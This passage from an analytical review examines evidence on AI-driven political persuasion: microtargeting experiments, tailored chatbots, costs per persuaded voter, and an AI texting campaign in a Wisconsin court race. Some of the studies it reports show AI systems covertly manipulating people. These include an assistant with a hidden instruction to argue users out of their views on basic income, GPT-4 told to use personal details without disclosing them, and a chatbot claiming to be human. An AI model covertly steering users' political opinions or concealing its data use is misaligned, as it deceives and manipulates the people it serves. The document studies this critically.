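In the first case, microtargeting yields 4.5 points against 3 for the best single message, a gain of 50 percent. In the second, it yields 4.25 against 4, a gain of about 6 percent. A different message still works best on each group in the second case, but message A works nearly as well as B on the group that prefers B. The gain in points is the share of voters who would get a different message, multiplied by how much better that message works on them. This is ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5 points in the first case and ½ × (3.5 − 3) = 0.25 in the second.

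The campaign also has to know who belongs to which group. If it misclassifies a share *e* of each group, the average effect falls to 4.5 − 3*e* in the first case and 4.25 − 0.75*e* in the second. In the first case, microtargeting has an advantage as long as the campaign classifies voters more accurately than a coin toss would. In the second, the advantage disappears once a third of voters are in the wrong group.

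A campaign can gain more from choosing whom to contact than from choosing what to send them. If the campaign in the second case can afford to reach only half the electorate, it gains 5 points per person by sending A only to group 1, instead of 4 by sending it to people at random. That extra point is four times what it could gain from matching messages to groups.

The best single message is a demanding standard, but many campaigns already meet a similar one by testing advertisements on survey participants before buying airtime. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents.

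Real messages could resemble either case. Coppock and colleagues found that presidential advertisements worked about equally well on everyone, which is closer to the second case. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found results closer to the first, at least on some issues. According to MIT News' *Study*, in 2022 they showed video advertisements for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, to more than 23,000 people, and trained a statistical model to predict which video would work best on whom. They then showed another 5,000 people the best video overall, a random video, or the one the model chose for them.

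Choosing which video to show each person by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single video. Using two, three or four attributes brought no further benefit. The gain varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Because the gain is relative to the effect of the best single video, its value to a campaign depends on how effective that video is outside a survey.

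The experiment used no text written by a language model. The researchers also had thousands of measured reactions to each policy's advertisements, which few campaigns have. David Rand, a co-author, pointed out that a company selling widgets on Facebook learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

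Hackenburg and Margetts ran the most direct test of whether a model can do without such data. They built a website that inserted participants' details into a request to GPT-4 and showed them the resulting message of about 200 words. The details came from a list of ten, including age, education, religion, occupation and party. The researchers chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. They told GPT-4 to use the details to choose its arguments and tone, without revealing that it had them.

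Of the 8,587 Americans in the final sample, about 64 percent read a message written for them, 16 percent read a generic one, 10 percent read one written for someone with different attributes, and the rest read nothing. Effects are given as percentage-point differences in support compared with those who read nothing.

| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to true details | Tailored to false details |
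|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did worse than the generic ones on average, though a gap of that size could easily be chance (P = 0.226). Working back from that P value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but one of half a point is still possible. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one.

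Wrong details about the reader reduced a message's persuasive effect more than correct details increased it. Messages written for the wrong kind of person had half the effect of generic messages, a statistically significant difference. A campaign with an outdated voter file could therefore make its messages less persuasive by personalising them.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a position may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented a group's beliefs inaccurately. Or it may have represented the average member accurately but written as if all members were alike, which readers can find off-putting. Participants barely noticed the tailoring. Those who read a message written for them were only about 4 points more likely to say that it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

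Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, put generic messages, tailored messages and conversations into the same design. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on the teaching of controversial subjects in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position, in one of four ways:

- a generic message;
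- a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn chat in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change.

The effects did not grow in that order, although the researchers had predicted they would. They were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest method. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position followed much the same pattern. The experiments could only detect differences between methods of at least about 1.5 to 2 points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

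A possible reason is that GPT-4 seems to have changed the wording for each reader but kept the same argument. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily.

Argyle and colleagues found that chats did no better than messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured advantages of 41 and 52 percent for chats. A likely cause of the difference is the length of the conversations. Participants in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues chatted for a few minutes at most, while those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues chatted for an average of nine minutes.

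### Matched against mismatched messages

Some papers that report a benefit from AI targeting did not compare tailored messages with generic ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took real political advertisements from Facebook and had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite each in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience (the tendency to seek out novelty) and one for people low in it. British participants rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements, from 1 to 5, and then took a personality test.

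Ratings were slightly higher when the advertisement suited the reader. For ChatGPT's versions, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement lowered the rating by 0.03 points. For GPT-3's versions, it lowered the rating by 0.01 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was larger for the original advertisements, at 0.07 to 0.08 points.

Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they add up. In a simulation of 100,000 people, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match brought 2,490 more people past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale, and the researchers compare this number with the margins that decide elections. But the experiments measured only how persuasive people found an advertisement, not whether their opinion of a policy or party had changed.

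*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments on a wider range of traits, with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT or its predecessor wrote texts to suit people's personality, motivation or moral values, and 20 of the 33 tests for an effect of this matching were statistically significant. Many of the texts advertised iPhones, sneakers or holidays.

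Each political text was an appeal for climate action that stressed one moral value. For three of the five values tested (loyalty, fairness and authority), participants tended to prefer the appeal that matched their own values. In another experiment, participants one standard deviation more liberal said they would give about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to a politician who used liberal appeals than to one who used conservative appeals. When each participant saw only one appeal, which is closer to how people see political messages in practice, matching still raised the ratings but had no detectable effect on intended donations.

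Comparing matched with mismatched messages can make tailoring look useful when it isn't. Suppose a generic message and a matched message each move someone by 5 points, and a mismatched one by 3. The experiment would show a 2-point advantage for matching, but a campaign that replaced its generic message with matched ones would gain nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts found roughly this pattern, with generic messages the most effective and mismatched ones the least.

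Matz and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their last experiment did compare personalised advertisements with generic ones, though only for consumer products. Personalised advertisements raised the amount people said they would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117. They made no detectable difference for Nike sneakers.

### Personal data in a conversation

The strongest evidence that a language model can exploit personal data comes from debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans to debate in writing for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. A computer chose each person's topic and side. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

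The researchers measured the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate, which is the chance that they would divided by the chance that they wouldn't. GPT-4 with personal data raised these odds by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had no data. This means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 percent of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

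That comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the data. Some later work, such as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), mistakenly cites the 81.2 percent as the benefit of personalisation. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent compared with humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives an increase of about 49 percent from the data alone.

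This is still a sizeable effect, but the evidence for it is thin. It only just reached significance (P = 0.04), and each version of GPT-4 took part in just 150 debates. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even the combined advantage over humans was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Human opponents who received the data did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

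The format may also have favoured personalisation. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had room for only a few arguments. They found no difference in style between its debates with and without personal data, and they suspect that it used the data to decide which issues to raise. A chatbot that writes 300 words per reply can raise all of them. If they are right, personal data might be more useful in a text message than in the long conversations used in most experiments, but none of these studies tested this.

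Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in ordinary conversations with a far larger sample and found much less. They tried three methods:

1. They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on past conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political details.
3. They used the same data in the reward model that picked the most promising of several draft replies.

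Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation in that study moved people by 9.4 points, about twenty times as much. A campaign would seldom have information about a voter's opinion and the reasons for it as precise as these models were given. But a chatbot without this information can prompt the voter for it during the conversation, which may be why having it in advance helped so little.

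Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, had GPT-4o talk in November 2024 with Americans about transgender rights. Participants first filled in a questionnaire on moral values, and the chatbot framed its arguments around the values each person considered most important. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 people either to a conversation of about six exchanges or to no conversation.

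The conversations raised support for transgender rights by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical method. Only 1,155 people took the follow-up survey a week later. Among them, the increase in warmth toward transgender people had shrunk from about 4 points on a 100-point scale to less than 2, and none of the remaining effects was distinguishable from zero after adjustment for dropouts.

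Crabtree and colleagues say they cannot separate the benefit of matching from the benefit of any persuasive conversation, because this experiment had no chatbot that argued without regard to the person's values. They found larger effects in conversations that stayed closer to the participant's values. But participants help steer a conversation, and those who were already open to the argument may have made a close match easier.

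### Why the results differ

The table shows what each experiment compared. Only the experiments in the first five rows measure what a campaign would gain by using a tailored message or chatbot instead of an untailored one.

| Experiment | Form and data | Compared with | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Finished videos, one to four attributes | Best single video | Up to 70% larger effect |
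| Hackenburg and Margetts | One written message, one to nine attributes | Generic message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | One written message, traits and beliefs | Generic message | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation, opinions and demographics | Chatbot without the data | 0.43 points higher |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate, six demographic items | GPT-4 without the data | About 49% higher odds of agreement |
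| Simchon and colleagues | One advertisement, one personality trait | Mismatched advertisement | 0.03 points per standard deviation on a 1–5 rating (ChatGPT) |
| Matz and colleagues | One advertisement or appeal, psychological traits | Mostly mismatched texts | 20 of 33 effects significant |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Conversation, moral values | No conversation | 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations |

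Among those five, the experiment by Tappin and colleagues found the largest benefit for written or filmed messages. They measured how thousands of people reacted to each video before matching videos to viewers, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from its training what, say, a 60-year-old Catholic nurse in Ohio would find convincing. A campaign could combine the two methods by having a model write many versions and then testing them, but it would have to pay for the tests.

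Researchers disagree about which personal data to use when testing microtargeting. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz wrote to the journal that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no effect from microtargeting, since they used "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape how people vote, and that campaigns can get these facts but seldom have psychological profiles. They also pointed out that their experiment measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited. They accepted that GPT-4 might not have tailored its messages enough and that future models could do better.

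Psychological data might well be more useful, but no experiment here shows that messages tailored with it persuade better than a generic political message. Richer profiles are also harder to use. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait, so they went back to using one trait at a time.

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* contrasts early experiments that cast doubt on the advantage of AI microtargeting with more recent ones that it describes as stronger evidence. But in 2025, Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, and Hackenburg and colleagues, using newer models than Salvi and colleagues had, found a very small one.

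### Rules that single out targeting

On this evidence, a provider or legislature that banned tailored political persuasion but allowed generic messages would remove little of a model's persuasive effect. The generic messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment moved people by 6.2 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot without personal data keeps about 95 percent of its effect. A ban would reduce persuasion more where campaigns microtarget with tested messages, at least on issues where groups respond as differently as in the first invented case.

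A provider would have trouble detecting microtargeting, however, because it may see only a request for ten versions of an advertisement, while the campaign uses its own texting or advertising software to choose who gets each one. Simchon and colleagues, for example, gave ChatGPT no personal data. They described a personality trait and asked for a version that would appeal to people high or low in it, and they noted in 2024 that this did not violate OpenAI's usage policies. A ban on targeting would be easiest to enforce against personalisation, because the request has to include the voter's details, but the evidence of a benefit is weaker there.

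Some reasons to restrict tailoring don't depend on its persuasive effect. It gives campaigns a motive to collect personal data, and it lets a candidate make different promises to different people. Matz and colleagues add that when every text is unique, an auditor can hardly reconstruct what any one person saw. Telling readers about the targeting would be a milder remedy than a ban, but it may not work. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies. The tailored advertisements kept an advantage over the others even with the warning.

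## Field evidence and the problem of reaching voters

The experiments on chatbots and written messages paid people for their attention, but campaigns have to reach unpaid voters, who can delete a text without reading it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

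### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and the persuasion has to fit in around them. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, much like ChatGPT, and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. Participants used it for four weeks so that they could get to know it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

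- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The hidden instruction limited the assistant to mentioning UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if it came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it touches on many everyday topics.

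Even so, the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the group. Ordinary users would probably have encountered the subject less, since the researchers paid participants for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

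Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about the same effect as Coppock and colleagues found for one presidential advertisement. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the effect was barely statistically significant, even on a one-sided test. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On the hypothetical ballot proposal, the covert assistant shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

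Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those who heard such an argument, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, but the effect of the open conversation would still have been about five times as large.

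The rest of the gap probably comes from how little the assistant said. It wrote a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot in the open conversation. Timing may have contributed too. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. But the researchers formed this subgroup after seeing how people had behaved, so the comparison is no longer a clean experiment.

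The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Participants with the covert assistant were more likely than those with the ordinary one to call their assistant biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the covert group didn't use its assistant measurably less during the study.

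### From a covert assistant to a campaign's bot

Velez and colleagues designed their experiment around the fear that a company such as OpenAI or xAI might secretly steer its own users. A campaign doesn't own an assistant that voters open ten times a week, but its bot can name the candidate in the first message, without waiting for someone to mention an issue such as taxes, and argue openly with anyone who replies. The figure of 0.034 standard deviations therefore doesn't predict what a campaign's texting bot would achieve.

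The figure of 0.36, from the same experiment, doesn't predict it either. Participants had the open conversation inside a paid survey, after three months in the project. The result shows that these participants were open to persuasion, so resistance to persuasion doesn't explain the weak covert effect, but it leaves unknown how many of them would have answered a political text from a stranger.

The scarcity of exposure does apply to campaigns, whose bots have to interest people in politics, a subject they rarely raise with chatbots on their own. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though every participant was a registered voter and the election was weeks away. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections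 or voting.

A campaign that is honest about its bot may lose little persuasive effect once a conversation has begun. Participants recognised the open chatbot's purpose, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chatbot on trying to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot was as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be a human. Neither experiment tested whether honesty affects how many people reply. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some voters seem more inclined to reply when they know they are texting an AI, but he called this evidence anecdotal.

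### Audience size against persuasiveness

The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them. In practice, audience size varies much more than persuasiveness. Popular digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

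Chatbots differ only modestly in persuasiveness from one another and from elite debaters. In the 2026 benchmark of commercial models, the best model was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the worst, and the AI in the 2026 contest had about the same advantage over elite debaters. A campaign with a reply rate of 1 percent would gain about as much by raising that rate to 1.6 percent as by replacing a team of champion debaters with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contest, accept that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion.

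The argument fits campaign texts less well than social media. A post can spread from a few hundred viewers to millions, but a text goes only to the phone numbers on a list, and the opposing campaign can text the same people. Only the share of recipients who respond can vary. Persuasiveness also trades off against exposure, because voters are least likely to sit through the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people most. A 30-second advertisement takes little of their time but has little effect on each viewer.

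A language model saves a campaign labour mainly after a voter has replied. Campaigns could already send a million texts cheaply, but they needed people to answer the responses. At ten minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take volunteers more than 3,300 hours. A model can handle all of them at once, but it does not help a campaign reach voters who never open the first text.

### The price of a persuaded voter

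Campaigns can pay to reach voters, so a practical way to compare methods of persuasion is by the cost of persuading one person. This is the cost of reaching someone divided by the probability that the contact changes their mind. Chen and colleagues estimated it for chatbots and for video advertisements.

Two initial survey experiments found chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. In the first, the chatbot and the video each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The cost estimates use the 5-point figure.

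For advertisements, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive in real life, where people only half-watch. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. Practitioners said YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip cost $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, which works out to $100 per persuaded voter.

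To recruit people to chat with a bot, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms, some of which offered $1 for a conversation. They also calculated what it would cost to recruit people through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
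| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The model itself cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest was the price of getting someone to start one.

These estimates favour the chatbot because they assume that advertisements keep only 1 percent of their survey effect in real life, the experts' lowest answer, and that chatbots keep all of it. The researchers acknowledge this, and they noticed from the transcripts that Prolific participants engaged more readily than people recruited through Meta. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The 1 percent figure has some support, though, since the corrected figures for campaign advertisements also imply that their effects in surveys are about 100 times those in the field.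 If advertisements do cost $100 per persuaded voter, the chatbots remain cheaper only if they keep at least half to three-quarters of their survey effect, depending on the recruitment method.

In the Meta figures, anyone who sent the bot a single message also counts as having had a full conversation. In the trial with a $1 reward, 102 people sent at least one message and 73 sent two or more. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy. Changing someone's vote between two well-known candidates is harder and would cost more.

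Newer models might lower the cost per persuaded voter. On the same tuition question, the 2026 benchmark measured an immediate effect of 20.3 points, compared with about 13 in the earlier experiment. If the larger effect fades at the same rate, the cost would fall by about a third.

Prices also do not measure how many votes a campaign could gain. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement with the reward, and 73 of them sent the bot at least two messages. At that rate, Chen and colleagues estimate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising, reaching 42 million people, would produce 21,000 votes. They conclude that conventional advertising is much easier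 to scale, although by their own estimates Meta would produce more votes if a campaign could reach half the adults in the country.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

In spring 2026, Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, tried an AI texting bot on a large share of Wisconsin's electorate to help the liberal candidate Chris Taylor win a seat on the state Supreme Court. Its co-founder Joe Bachman told Wisconsin Public Radio that most residents still didn't know whom to support less than two months before the vote (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The group hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided.

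The race, which Taylor won easily, suited the method. Candidates for the court appear on the ballot without party labels, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact works best where voters lack that cue. The bot didn't pose as a human, and one message introduced it as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions" about Taylor's record.

The deployment reportedly texted 1,172,587 voters and led to 21,316 conversations, at a cost of about $84,000. News coverage supports the number of voters texted but gives a lower count of conversations. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News also reported more than 10,000 conversations, in less than three weeks. Neither outlet gave a cost.

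The two counts could both be true, but they probably measure different things, because a group promoting its work would hardly describe 21,316 replies as "over 10,000". The lower figure may count people and the higher one conversations, with a voter who wrote back on two separate days counted twice. That would mean about two conversations per person. However, Deseret News used the lower number for conversations. The lower figure may instead be an earlier count, since Convos lets recipients text the same number again at any time during the campaign. All of these figures must have come from Convos or its client, who have an interest in making the results look good, and no outsider has published an audit of them. On these figures, the share of voters who conversed is between 0.9 and 1.8 percent.

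### How many voters write back

Other attempts to start conversations with voters produced similar rates.

| Attempt | People or texts | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement with $1 reward (Chen and colleagues) | 8,253 people | 73 with two or more messages | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts in 2026 (NPR) | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Convos in Wisconsin, lower count | 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | 0.9% |
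| Convos in Wisconsin, higher count | 1,172,587 people | 21,316 | 1.8% |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, gave NPR a much higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, but his totals work out to about 1 percent. Both figures could be right if the firm texts each person several times, since its 2.5 million texts might then have gone to only half a million people. A reply also may not lead to a conversation, because many people write back only to make the texts stop.

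Santalucia added that 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. That is close to the length of the conversations in the 2026 contest, where the median was six messages from each side. So even on the industry's own figures, only 0.5 to 2 percent of everyone contacted would have the kind of conversation that researchers have shown to be persuasive.

The rate could fall as more campaigns adopt the technique. Campaigns & Elections reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and that Apple and other companies now filter some of them out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns does digital marketing for Democrats, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI should be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". A bot that replies in seconds might win some of these people back,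 but the low cost of its replies also gives every campaign a reason to send more texts.

### What the Wisconsin texts may have bought

The $84,000 came to about 7 cents per text, or about $3.94 for each of the 21,316 conversations, close to the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid through Meta. The cost per vote depends on how many of those conversations changed a vote.

| Share of conversations that won a vote | Votes, at 21,316 conversations | Cost per vote | Votes, at 10,000 conversations | Cost per vote |
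|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 426 | $197 | 200 | $420 |
| 4% | 853 | $99 | 400 | $210 |
| 10% | 2,132 | $39 | 1,000 | $84 |

The shares in the left-hand column are guesses based on survey experiments. In the American presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, a conversation with a pro-Harris bot raised Harris's share of intended votes by 2.1 points. The effect could well be larger in a judicial race with less familiar candidates, so one row uses 4 percent. The 10 percent row roughly matches the largest gaps between opposing bots in Canada and Poland, which makes it optimistic for a campaign using one bot.

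Each estimate also assumes that every conversation was with a different person who went on to vote, and that the effect lasted until election day. The last assumption is fairly safe for a three-week operation. It is less safe to assume that the conversations resembled those in the experiments, since an exchange in which a voter only asked where to find a polling place may count as a conversation. Convos co-founder Tom Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that the company's bot, unlike ChatGPT or Gemini, relies solely on data from its client, Defend Our Courts. It may therefore have fewer facts to offer than the chatbots in the experiments, although it may also make fewer false claims.

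The calculation leaves out any effect the text had on the 98 percent or more of recipients who didn't converse. Some of them may have read it and remembered Taylor's name, which would make the operation cheaper per vote than calculated, while others may have resented it. The $84,000 may also leave out costs such as staff time or the work of identifying undecided voters.

The greatest weakness is that Defend Our Courts reported no control group. People who reply to a text about a candidate may already be leaning towards her. Taylor won by a wide margin, so many undecided voters would have ended up supporting her without a text. If 1,000 people went from undecided to supportive in the chat logs, an unknown share would have done so anyway. The number of votes gained could be 2,000 or none, and no one can work it out from the election result.

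### The missing trial

No campaign or researcher appears to have published a randomised test of campaign texts or calls made by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that researchers have measured how texts from human volunteers affect voter behaviour, but those results don't show what a bot adds.

The obvious experiment, texting a random half of the list and surveying both halves after the election, would fail in a case like Wisconsin because the effect would be averaged over many people who never converse. If 1.8 percent of recipients converse and 4 percent of those change their vote, the average effect across the texted half is 0.07 percentage points. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small in a close race, researchers would need survey answers from more than seven million people in each half, and Wisconsin has only about six million inhabitants. Even if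 10 percent of those who conversed changed their vote, researchers would need more than a million answers from each half.

A better design would wait for voters to reply, then have the bot make the case for the candidate to half of them and discuss something neutral, such as voting hours, with the other half. Because everyone in both halves chose to reply, any later difference between them would be the effect of the argument. With 21,316 repliers, such a trial could detect an effect of about 2 points if everyone answered the follow-up survey. If only one in ten answered, it could detect an effect of about 6 points, which is enough to confirm the optimistic 10 percent but not the more modest 4.

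Effects on turnout would be easier to test than persuasion, since official records show who voted and researchers wouldn't need a survey. To test persuasion, the campaign would have to set aside half of the voters who replied as a control group and not try to persuade them. A vendor would also risk learning that its product doesn't work, and it can already advertise the number of conversations without running a test.

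## What campaigns have done with language models

No public register lists what campaigns use language models for, so the evidence comes from surveys of consultants, spending filings, accounts by practitioners and vendors, and counts of advertisements. The figures often seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

### Surveys of campaign professionals

The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed its members about AI in 2025 and again in March 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57 percent of 213 respondents said they used AI for work at least once a day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. The share using it at least a few times a week rose from 59 to 83 percent.

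The real increase in daily AI use may be a little smaller, because the 2025 survey included 61 lapsed members among its 200 respondents (AAPC Foundation, 2025), while the 2026 survey went to members. If lapsed members were half as likely as current ones to use AI daily, the rate among current members in 2025 would have been about 40 percent, which still leaves a large rise.

Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, cites the New York Times for a survey in which 87 percent of campaigners and strategists used AI daily. The figure almost certainly comes from the May 2026 online survey of 68 campaign professionals and combines daily users with those who used AI several times a week. The first group was 63 percent of respondents and the second 24 percent, according to Anchor Change, the newsletter of Katie Harbath, who helped run the survey. The 87 percent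 is therefore comparable to the AAPC's 83 percent, and the 63 percent to its 57 percent. With only 68 respondents, the margin of error on the 63 percent is about 11 points, so the two surveys agree.

Republican consultants use AI more than Democratic ones. In the 2026 AAPC survey, 64 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats used it daily. With about 96 respondents from each party, the margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 14 points, but the previous year's survey found a gap of 16 points, and the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. Higher Ground Labs puts the Republican lead at roughly 20 points, citing data from an AAPC committee.

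The surveys disagree about which models each party uses. In the AAPC survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans used ChatGPT, compared with 43 and 74 percent in the May survey. The AAPC survey deserves more weight because it was larger. The May survey had only about 25 Democrats, since its one Democratic Grok user made up 4 percent of them. In that survey, 82 percent of Democrats named Claude, but according to Anchor Change this reflects use and not necessarily preference, since many respondents used several models. In the AAPC survey, ChatGPT was the most widely used AI tool in both parties, although the share of consultants using Claude rose from 10 to 42 percent in a year.

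The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini to write code and analyse data, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A committee official said Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools.

Campaigns may use AI often without using it much to persuade voters. When the AAPC asked members how AI had been most valuable to their work, 38 percent chose drafting proposals, presentations and other internal or client material, and 37 percent chose summarising large volumes of text. Between 20 and 26 percent, depending on the year, chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, and about a fifth chose advertising scripts, talking points or speeches. The question was about value rather than frequency, so a consultant who writes every fundraising email with ChatGPT might still have chosen something else.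 The list of answers didn't include conversations with voters.

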